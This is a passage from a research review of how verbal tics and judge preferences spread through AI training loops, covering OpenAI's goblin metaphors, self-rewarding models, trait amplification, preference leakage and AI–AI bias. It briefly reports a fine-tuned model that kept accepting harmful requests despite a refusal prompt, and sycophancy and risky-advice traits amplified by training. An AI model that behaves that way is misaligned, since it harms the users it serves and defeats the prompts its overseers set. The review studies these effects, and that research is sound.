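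A prompt can hide a trained habit without fully removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2 per cent of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

The evaluation website Arena.ai also found that GPT-5.5 used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often, especially outside its high-thinking mode, according to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026), a repost of a press article. This supports OpenAI's claim that the habit existed, but the explanation of its cause depends on the company's own analysis of data that outsiders cannot inspect.

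There is little evidence about later models. 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, reports that an OpenAI researcher said the company had fixed the problem. The researcher said the model would now mention goblins in suitable amounts, where they were cute or appropriate, but the report gives no figures.

In September, OpenAI published a note about the prose of two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the note as covering stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail, with side-by-side examples. Wu, Li and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any company. There seems to be no public count of how often GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 mentions goblins.

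If OpenAI removed both the reward and the creature examples before training GPT-5.6, even a large fall in goblin metaphors would not show which change worked. Making both changes at once is sensible for a company that wants to eliminate the metaphors, but it removes a useful comparison for anyone trying to learn whether the habit passed through reused text.

### Writing about goblins and preferring them

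The case is good evidence that a reward applied in one setting can spread a stylistic habit to others. It is weaker evidence about preference, because OpenAI measured what its models wrote but did not test which text they preferred when acting as judges.

To test whether the models prefer creature metaphors, researchers could have successive releases judge pairs of answers that are identical except for one such metaphor. Each release would see every pair in both orders, without the Nerdy prompt. If later releases chose the answer with the metaphor more often than both earlier releases and human readers did, the models would have come to favor these metaphors when judging text as well as when writing it.

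The reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins, but OpenAI does not say what produced the reward. If a language model graded the answers for nerdiness, this was AI feedback. If the reward came from a model trained on human choices, the original bias may have come from people, and only the reuse of answers in training would involve one model learning from another.

OpenAI investigated the goblin metaphors because people found them strange, so the incident provides little evidence about how often rewards create habits that nobody finds strange. A gradual increase in sentences of similar length, for example, would probably not have drawn the same attention.

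### Finding a habit that nobody has noticed

OpenAI's audit depended on someone suggesting the right words. Once the researcher had named "goblin" and "gremlin", colleagues could count them, see which personality used them most and sort answers by whether they contained either word. Developers would have to compare many features across releases and look for unusual changes to find a habit that nobody had named.

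Finding an overused word without already suspecting it requires far more text than checking a suspected one. Suppose a word appears once in every 10,000 answers and then becomes 175 per cent more common, as "goblin" did. In 100,000 answers from each release, the count would rise from about 10 to 27 or 28, enough to convince someone who already suspected that word. But someone scanning 50,000 words for any change would expect well over a hundred equally improbable differences by chance. With a million answers from each release, the count would rise from about 100 to 275, which would stand out even in a search of all 50,000 words.

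Both releases would have to answer the same requests, since a surge of interest in fantasy games would also produce more mentions of goblins. Someone would then have to read the words in context, because frequency alone cannot identify a verbal tic, which Wu and colleagues define as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. OpenAI, for example, found legitimate uses of "frog".

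Developers who counted only words would still miss habits of rhythm, sentence structure or argument. They would need to measure these too, for example by counting the recurring sequences of parts of speech that Shaib and colleagues describe, and check whether each reward favours answers that score high on these measures. They would also need human answers to the same requests, because comparing two releases would not reveal a habit that both share equally.

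## Repeated training on a model's own text and judgments

The goblin loop at OpenAI was an accident, but other researchers have built similar loops on purpose. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, in which one model answers prompts, scores its own answers, trains on those scores and repeats the cycle. If a preference for machine prose can strengthen itself, it could easily do so here, because each version of the model learns from answers that the previous version wrote and scored.

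### A judge that trains on its own verdicts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the method and measures changes in both the model's answers and its judging. The researchers suspected that self-rewarding models stop improving because they aren't trained to judge better. They therefore also had the model act as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own verdicts on the same answer and choosing the more accurate one.

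The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. In every round, the model wrote seven answers per prompt and marked each answer out of five eleven times, and the researchers averaged the marks. DPO then trained the model on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers and, in the first two rounds, on pairs of verdicts that the meta-judge had ranked. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. A version without the meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent. A GPT-4 model judged the comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect a machine judge's preferences.

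The judge became more lenient with training. Over two rounds, its average mark for answers by the same original Llama model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7. The meta-judge probably caused this by training the judge to give high marks. After one round of training, the meta-judge chose the verdict with the higher mark in 98 per cent of cases, up from 63 per cent. It also chose whichever verdict came first in 68 per cent of cases, up from 44 per cent.

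If a judge adds 0.6 points to every answer, the answers keep the same order and DPO receives the same pairs, so uniformly higher scores do not amount to a preference for machine style. But the scale stops at five. Once most answers score close to the maximum, the scores barely reflect real differences in quality, and a slight stylistic preference can decide which answer wins.

The scoring rubric already contained one such preference. It gives the fourth of its five points to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a good answer in the voice of a knowledgeable forum user could lose that point even before any self-training. The researchers did not compare human and machine answers of equal quality, so their results don't show whether the penalty grew. They did compare the judge's rankings of human-written answers with people's rankings. Agreement improved at first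 but slipped in later rounds, perhaps because the judge trained on the model's own answers, which had become less like human ones.

Training on answers alone can also change how a model judges. The version without the meta-judge did not train on any verdicts after its initial fine-tuning. After each round of training, it picked the best and worst of seven answers by the original Llama. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with 60 per cent of these choices after the first round and 78 per cent after the fourth. The model may have become a better judge, or its preferences may have moved closer to GPT-4's.

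Developers can restrain a stylistic feature they know about. Because the judge favoured long answers, the researchers used the shortest top-scoring answer as the preferred one and the longest low-scoring answer as the rejected one. In the fourth round, answers averaged 2,003 characters with this rule and 2,212 without it.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a simplified version of the loop becomes stable. Their model does not write verdicts. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so the model rewards whatever it already tends to write. A penalty keeps each new model close to the current one. If training reached the exact optimum in every round, the probability π(y) of an answer y would become

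π(next)(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + a)

where a is positive, and larger when the penalty is weaker. Take two phrasings with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and let a = 1. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent. The more common phrasing rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96, only because it started ahead.

Real training has a limited number of examples, and the main theorem bounds the resulting error. It concerns the share of prompts for which the model is still unsure of its favourite answer, meaning that it gives this answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. After T rounds with n pairs each, that share is at most of the order of

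1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ measures the initial model's uncertainty as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so even a very uncertain model can become confident. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely answer, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the next most likely.

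The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero and that the type of model can represent the ideal result of the update. These assumptions are reasonable for short answers to maths problems, but c becomes tiny for prose. If every token in the most likely 400-token story had a probability of 90 per cent, the whole story would have a probability of 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The bound would then be uninformative unless each round had about 10¹⁸ pairs.

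Even for short answers, the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident in the answer it already prefers, which people may or may not like. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit the model to any outside preference. A model that started with plain, human-sounding phrasing would settle on it, so an assistant that already favours machine phrasing would presumably keep that instead.

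The gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few rounds. Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed a variant named CREAM, attributed this to bias that accumulates in the model's own rewards. Their remedy, as Fu and colleagues describe it, adds a term to training that makes the rewards more consistent between rounds. Consistent rewards can still be biased, for example if the judge favours lists in every round.

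### Seven traits over repeated rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows stronger when each model trains on text written by its predecessor. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They used machine-written examples to give an initial model one of seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, a tendency to give risky advice ("misalignment"), or pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

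GPT-4o mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and separately for coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait, a threshold they chose to exceed the random variation between runs.

| Training method | Starting point of each round | Result |
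|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or decayed |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Previous round's model | Reliable growth for some traits |
| DPO | Initial model | Little growth |

With SFT, every round restarted from the initial model, so only the text carried the trait forward. The lucky trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40, but it fell almost to zero by the sixth round when the first model had trained on 26. Bliss stayed roughly constant with larger datasets of 250 or 1,000 answers per round. With enough examples at the start, it lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

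The document experiments imitated training on web text on a small scale. Models continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and their successors trained on these continuations. They covered three traits and four models. Amplification occurred in 12 runs, 4.4 per cent of the total, and was sensitive to the amount of data. In the clearest cases, a trait grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

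Growth under SFT was also hard to repeat. The researchers made 170 attempts to reproduce amplified runs from the same first model with new random choices, and 43 showed amplification again. When they retrained the first model as well, only one of 170 did. This was partly because they had used barely enough starting examples to produce the trait, so the retrained model often failed to acquire it, which left nothing to amplify.

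The results were different with DPO, where the preferred answers in every round after the first came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each round continued training the previous round's model, bliss and the lucky trait grew under many settings, in some runs to an extreme. Cynicism grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly held steady. An aggressive setting with large datasets produced some growth, which stopped after the second round.

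Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents, continuing from the previous model instead of restarting, and found no significant amplification. DPO differs because it contrasts two sets of answers. Suppose a trait appears in 10 per cent of the initial model's answers and 30 per cent of the latest model's. A model that imitates the latest answers should end up near 30 per cent, while one that learns to prefer them over the initial answers can go beyond 30.

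Amplification usually damaged the writing. Under SFT, the lucky model eventually produced almost nothing but emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Under DPO, coherence scores generally stayed higher, but the average sentence became much shorter. One blissful answer included the lines "You're not broken. You're not failing. You're simply... human." In the DPO runs that stayed coherent, the range of plausible next words widened as the trait grew stronger, so the models were not just repeating a few phrases.

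### From personas to prose style

These traits are personas and beliefs, so the study is only indirect evidence about machine style. Some of the recorded changes were stylistic, including shorter sentences and more emojis. Models with amplified sycophancy also used a praise template, "You're not just X, you're Y". Stylistic habits can therefore grow along with a persona, but the researchers did not study whether they grow without one.

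Machine style also differs from an added persona in that it is an assistant's ordinary behaviour, so the persona's decay is poor evidence that machine style would decay. Roe and colleagues added traits that their initial models showed weakly or not at all, so each restart pulled the model back towards its ordinary behaviour. The chat experiments used finished assistants as initial models, so when a mystical persona faded, the prose presumably returned to normal assistant prose.

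Repeated training may be more likely to strengthen traits that a model already has. Roe and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who proved that repeated training amplifies biases in a model's starting assumptions and confirmed this with a DPO experiment on answer length. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that models which repeatedly refined their own output became more fluent but also preferred their own writing more strongly. The Xu study provides evidence about how models judge text, which is much rarer in this literature than evidence about how they write.

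In the DPO experiment by Roe and colleagues, the latest model's answer always won, as if users always liked the newest model best. The experiment had no judge that could change. It shows how strongly such a preference can affect writing, but it does not test whether the trained model would itself choose blissful or lucky answers if a developer used it as a judge.

### Continuing a model or starting again

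Whether these results are reassuring depends on how developers build successive models. The SFT experiments resemble training a new base model and then fine-tuning it on answers by older models, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. But the experiments restarted from the same initial model each time, whereas a new base model is trained on newer data, which may contain text by older models.

Repeatedly updating a deployed model with fresh user preferences is closer to the continual DPO experiment. In the self-rewarding loops described above, each round also trains the previous round's model. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial assistant's latest release is a new model or an old one trained further.

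The choice of preference pairs also matters. Few developers would always mark the newest model's answer as better, but some do choose the preferred answer by which model wrote it. The Olmo 3 team, for example, paired answers from two Qwen models and preferred the bigger model's. If the bigger model also had a stronger machine style, the preferred answers would show more of that style than the rejected ones, much as they did with personas in the continual DPO experiment. However, Olmo 3 went through this training only once, not in repeated rounds that built on one another.

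Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on the same weights. They also suggest tracking undesirable traits that human raters may reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. Amplification was rare in their experiments, but most rounds used at most about a thousand examples, so it may not be rare in training on millions of answers.

### How selection changes the mix of styles

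In the SFT experiments, each model trained on its predecessor's answers without anyone picking out the better ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when someone does. In each round, a model produces K samples and a person picks one, with probabilities proportional to exp(r), where r is the sample's reward. For two samples, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model then learns to reproduce the distribution of the picks. As K becomes very large, the probability p(x) of a text x changes to

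p(next)(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over everything the current model writes. Text with an above-average value becomes more common, and the rest becomes rarer.

In an invented example, a model writes in two styles of equal quality, one typical of machines and one plain. The machine style's reward is ln 1.5 higher, so it would win 60 per cent of direct comparisons. With large K, each round multiplies the odds of machine style by 1.5. The table shows machine style's share of the model's output.

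| Round | Large K | K = 2 | Large K, half the data fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 35% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% | 32% |
| 4 | 84% | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 30% |

The last column assumes that 20 per cent of the human text has the features of machine style. If p is the current share of machine style in the model's output, the next share is

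p(next) = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 1.5p / (1 + 0.5p)

With fresh human text, the share stops growing at about 29 per cent, nine percentage points above the share for human writers. With K = 2, it would settle at about 24 per cent.

The judge in this example favours machine style by the same mild amount in every round (s stays at 10 points in s(next) = g·s + c), yet the style's share of the text rises from 50 to 88 per cent. Increasingly machine-like prose over several generations is therefore not evidence that the judges' preference has grown.

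The selection method also matters. If a developer always kept the higher-scoring of two answers, machine style would win every mixed pair, and its share would rise from 50 per cent to 75 per cent after one round and 94 per cent after two. Ferbach and colleagues show that, when K is large, t rounds of their gentler selection have the same effect as one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t for moving away from the initial model. The penalty shrinks as t grows, so many mild rounds can have the same effect as one round of very strong optimization.

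They also prove that without fresh data, the model ends up producing only the highest-reward text it could produce at the start. When the training set includes human data, they can bound how far the model moves away from that data if the selected samples make up less than 1/K of the set, where K is the number of samples each one is chosen from. For a choice between two samples, the limit is half.

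Their experiments used toy data and small images. In one, they selected images that a classifier could identify with confidence, without favouring any of the ten classes. The classes still became increasingly unequal over repeated rounds, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A judge of writing quality could end up favouring lists in the same way. When selected images made up one-third of the training data and real images made up the rest, the classes stayed roughly equal.

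In similar image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that real images pulled the model back towards the real distribution, but a small number of them could not counteract selections designed to mislead the model.

### When two models train on each other's output

Most models also train on text that other models wrote and that other people selected. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's. They proved that both models settle into a stable state if each round contains enough real data. The proof assumes mathematical conditions that large neural networks do not strictly meet. However, selecting more data to suit one model's users does not always bring that model closer to what those users want.

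In their main image experiment, one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the share of selected images in the warm model's training data from 50 to 60 per cent. This improved the model's score with its own users when no more than 30 per cent of its synthetic data came from the other model. When more did, the same change lowered the score, because the additional selected images reflected conflicting preferences.

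The same could happen with prose if a developer selects for plain writing but draws much of its data from models whose developers select for ornate writing. The size of any such effect is unknown, because the study's one text experiment dealt with a different problem. It trained a summarising model and a paraphrasing model, each with half a billion parameters, entirely on each other's kind of input. Each model improved on the other's inputs but hardly changed on its own inputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang attribute this to the mismatch between the training and test inputs, which hid any effect of conflicting preferences.

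### Machine text on the web

Developers choose the answers they use for post-training, but machine text also reaches base models through the web pages in their training data. The human half of the data in the earlier example may therefore include some machine text. Suppose that half is web text, and the latest model wrote a share of it in the same mix of styles as its other output. People wrote the rest and still use machine style 20 per cent of the time. The other half is selected model output, as before.

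| Machine-written share of the web text | Where the model's use of machine style settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% |

A modest amount of machine text on the web does little to strengthen a model's preference for machine style. The preference grows faster as human text becomes scarce, because only human text counteracts it.

Without selection, the style would fade even if the web contained machine text. If a model imitated web text that was 20 per cent machine-written (g = 0.2 and c = 0 in the inheritance formula), it would keep only a fifth of its predecessor's excess over human writers. An excess of 30 percentage points would fall to 6 in the next model and 1.2 in the one after. The decay would be slower if the web were mostly machine-written, but it would still happen as long as people kept contributing text in their own style.

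But people select what they put on the web. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and a public dataset, JourneyDB, collects those choices. People probably also share the chatbot answers they like more often than the ones they don't, so the text a company later collects already reflects users' tastes.

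This is a different problem from model collapse, in which repeated training on model output degrades quality and removes rare content. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated collapse in models trained indiscriminately on earlier models' output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the real data when adding synthetic data can prevent collapse. A model trained on enough human text to prevent collapse may still use more machine style than human writers do, as in the example above.

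Human writing can change as well. Qiu and colleagues (2025), cited by Roe and colleagues, propose that models influence the beliefs of their users, who then write the text on which later models train. If the same happened with style, human text would do less to counter the model's preference for machine style. In the example, if people came to use machine style 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, the model would settle at 40 per cent even if people wrote every page on the web. That is the same level it reached when people kept their old habits and machines wrote half of the web text.

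## Whether judges and data from several model families help

Developers who can't get enough human text or human judgments could use models from several families. If each judge favours its own family's writing, a panel of judges from different families should cancel the individual biases, and training text from several families should dilute the habits of each. Mixing families helps if this bias is the main problem, but if models from different families share a preference for machine style, a mixed panel will have it too.

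### What averaging removes

In an invented example, judges from families A and B score texts of equal quality. Each judge adds 1 point to any machine-written text and another 0.6 points to text from its own family. Family C has no judge on the panel.

| Points added | Text by A | Text by B | Text by C | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Judge B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
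| Average | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

A and B get the same average score, but human text is still 1.3 points behind both. With one judge from each of k families, text from those families leads human text by 1 + 0.6/k points, so adding families to the panel brings the lead closer to 1 point but never below it. The panel also gives A and B a small advantage over C, which would matter to a new developer whose models no one uses as judges.

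A panel that votes can even strengthen a shared preference, because voting reduces the random error that dilutes each judge's bias. Suppose each judge picks a machine text over an equally good human one 60 per cent of the time, and the judges' choices are otherwise independent. A majority of three judges then picks the machine text 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 73 per cent of the time.

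The same applies to mixed training text. If family A uses a phrase in 4 per cent of its answers and the other three families never use it, the phrase appears in 1 per cent of a dataset drawn equally from all four. If all four use lists in 60 per cent of their answers, lists appear in 60 per cent of the dataset.

### How a teacher's style reaches its student

A judge can favour a model family's style in text that no member of the family wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that score a "student" model trained on text from a "teacher" related to the judge. It considers three relationships between teacher and judge: they are the same model, they belong to the same family, or one descends from the other, through further training or by learning from its text.

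Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train separate student copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They avoided the instruction-tuned versions because those might already have learned from other models' text. The three teachers also served as judges, comparing pairs of the students' answers on two standard benchmarks.

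The study's "leakage score" compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both teachers. For example, if GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 per cent of the time when judged by GPT-4o but only 40 per cent when judged by Gemini, its average is 50 per cent. Sixty is a fifth higher than 50, so that student's score is 20 per cent. The researchers then average the scores of the two students in the pair.

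The score was 23.6 per cent for Mistral students and 27.9 per cent for Qwen students when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini. It was 16.4 and 21.9 per cent with Llama and Gemini, and close to zero, at −0.1 and 1.7 per cent, with GPT-4o and Llama.

That last result may mean that only Gemini favours its own students, or that GPT-4o and Llama favour each other's students as much as their own. Either way, a mixed panel of GPT-4o and Llama would have no opposite biases to cancel, even though the two models come from different companies.

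Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral student models and models from the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
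| Same family, close version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

The second and third rows cover two generations of students. A Mistral student trained on the teacher's answers wrote new answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral trained on those. The original teacher still favoured this second student, with a score about 80 to 95 per cent of the first student's. In the formula s(next) = g·s + c, that would suggest a large g for style, but the estimate is rough because the score measures win rates instead of stylistic features and each student had learned only from its predecessor's text. When the researchers replaced part of the teacher's text with human writing or text from other models, the score fell roughly in proportion, and they found no threshold of teacher text below which it disappeared.

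The judges favoured their students' answers even though they did little or no better than guessing when asked to identify them. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82.4 per cent of the time.

To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when Qwen changed style, such as sentence rhythm, and to 9.8 per cent when it changed formatting. For the Llama and Gemini students, either change lowered the score only from 18.8 to about 14.5 per cent. Changing individual words had the smallest effect in both pairs. Because Qwen has its own style, the rewriting partly replaced one machine style with another.

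A student model can thus pick up a teacher's habits by imitation and then get higher scores for them from the teacher or related models. If developers train on those scores, they reinforce the habits. Forbidding a judge to score its own answers does not prevent this. When GPT-4.1 labelled pairs for Olmo 3, for example, some of the open models whose answers it compared may have learned from GPT text.

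Training students on a judge's choices gave the judge much less of this advantage than training them on its text. In another test, Li and colleagues first trained students on human-written examples, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two existing answers to each prompt and trained the students on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for imitation. One likely reason is that the judge could only reward features that already differed between the two answers. Using judges from several model families may therefore matter less than taking the example answers from several families.

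These experiments measured how students write and how teachers judge that writing. They did not use the students as judges, so they do not show whether students learn a teacher's preferences along with its style.

### Twenty judges and their own answers

A judge that often picks its own answer may do so because that answer is better. To separate bias from quality, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

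Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only cases in which it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same model chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1 per cent of the time, about 31 percentage points above a baseline of 43.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 per cent of the time, about 23 points below a baseline of 42.2 per cent. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable difference from the baseline.

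Seven of the twenty judges failed a basic competence test, which required them to choose the clearly better of two answers at least 80 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues treat the bias figures for these seven as practically meaningless. Of the other thirteen, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8, and three fell in between.

These results support using mixed panels, because some models favour their own answers and others disfavour them, so these biases partly cancel. On a simple average, the twenty models favour their own answers by less than 2 points. A panel of three or four could still be unbalanced if all its members happened to favour their own answers.

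The matching by quality was reasonable but imperfect. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping agreed with the machine scores on 79.8 per cent of pairs, most of which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to separate. The baseline also does not remove some ordinary stylistic preferences. A judge that favours lists and writes more of them than its competitors would choose its own answers unusually often, even if authorship had no effect on its choices.

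This design could not detect a preference that all models share. Every answer came from a model, so the judges never had to choose between model and human text, and two models decided which answers were equally good.

### A preference that models share

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries, and had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) write competing versions. Each model then recommended a product, paper or film after reading one human and one machine description of the same item, in both orders. Human research assistants also chose between the human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written them.

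The table gives the share of choices in favour of the machine's version.

| Item | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models chose machine text more often than people did in every case except GPT-3.5's film summaries. The gap was by far the largest for products, where people mostly preferred the human description.

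The human comparison is the weakest part of the experiment. It used only 13 human assistants, six for each kind of item, and they could also answer that they had no preference. The human and model texts also did not always contain the same information. For products, GPT-4 first extracted a list of features from the human description, and the models wrote from that list. For films, the models received only the title and year, so plot details had to come from their training data.

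Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used these data to ask whether the models preferred their own prose to other models'. Because the same five models wrote and judged, the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five table. Żatuchin rebuilt the tables from counts in the original study's public files, 21,828 valid choices in all, and fitted

y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ·[i = j] + error

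Here y(i, j) is the share of choices in which judge j picked writer i's text over the human version. a(i) measures how attractive writer i's text is to all judges, and b(j) measures how strongly judge j favours machine text in general. The last bracket is 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. In a complete table like this one, γ equals the average share when judges read their own text minus the average share when they read another model's.

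For products, the models chose their own text over the human version 78.8 per cent of the time, and another model's text over the human version 77.5 per cent of the time. The figures were 60.5 and 61.5 per cent for papers, and 67.4 and 62.0 per cent for films. Across all three, the models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than another model's, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The judge that chose a model's text most often was that same model in only 4 of 15 cases, compared with the 3 expected by chance.

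All five model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time. Averaging the choices of a mixed panel of these models would therefore remove almost none of the preference for GPT-4's descriptions.

Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a commercial interest. Whether models share one taste is relevant to that business, but the analysis uses public counts that other researchers can check.

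### How small a premium the experiment could detect

Finding no clear effect is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. To check this, Żatuchin added artificial own-model premiums to simulated tables and ran the same statistical test on each. With all three kinds of item combined, the test would detect a 5-point premium 97 per cent of the time and a 3.4-point premium 80 per cent of the time. For films alone, it would detect a 5-point premium only 42 per cent of the time, so the film result of 5.4 points could be a real effect or noise.

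The test compares the observed premium with the premiums produced by shuffling the judges' labels. There are 120 ways to assign five judges to five writers, and if model identity doesn't matter, the real assignment should not give an unusually large premium. In the combined data, 17 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the observed one.

Results for different pairs of writer and judge varied more than chance would explain with this many choices. In one case, the share of choices in favour of the machine text rose from 54 to 70 per cent between runs of the same comparison, while the number of unusable answers rose from 22 to 142. Treating every choice as independent evidence would have ignored this variation and suggested that models clearly prefer their own text. More choices by the same models would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, and adding models would help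 more. With one kind of item, a test with five models and 3,000 choices per pair has an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point preference for own-model text. A test with eight models has about the same chance with 200 choices per pair.

Position bias, which was strong in some cases, could also have hidden an extra preference for a judge's own text. Llama chose by position in 72 per cent of comparisons involving its own product descriptions, and in only 26 per cent of those involving other models' descriptions. But when Żatuchin removed choices decided by position from the four sets of comparisons that allowed this check, the average difference between own and other text stayed about the same.

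### Why own-model preference appears in some studies

Yang and colleagues found large own-model preferences among newer judges, while the older models in the reanalysis showed little or none. The studies also used different comparisons. Judges in one study chose between two machine texts, while judges in the other chose between a machine text and a human one. In the second kind of comparison, a strong shared preference for machine text can make an own-model preference hard to detect.

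Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge's shared preference for machine text makes the odds of choosing it over human text 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. If a preference for its own model's text multiplies those odds by 1.22, the probability rises by only 2 points, to 90 per cent. In an otherwise even contest between two machine texts, the same multiplier raises the probability that the judge chooses its own text by 5 points, from 50 to 55 per cent.

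This probably explains only part of the difference, because the paper abstracts were far from this ceiling and still showed no premium. Żatuchin also repeated the analysis using log-odds, where the ceiling matters less. The premium estimated that way would change a 50% chance of winning by only about 1 percentage point.

In some settings, judges seem to favor answers from other models in their family. Żatuchin cites a study of nine judges by Philipp and colleagues (2026), which used medical questions, with physicians' ratings as the standard. Judges gave answers from related models an extra 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. In the product, paper and film data, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, and they chose each other's text slightly less than expected, but a single pair is little evidence about families in general.

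### Similar answers from different companies

A shared preference would be less surprising if models from different companies also wrote alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then measured the similarity between different models' answers to the same request, again using vectors. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though mostly because answers to different requests are about different things.

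DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver, much like the convergence within single models described earlier. Jiang and colleagues also found the 50 most similar answers to each request across all the models. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, though they could all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

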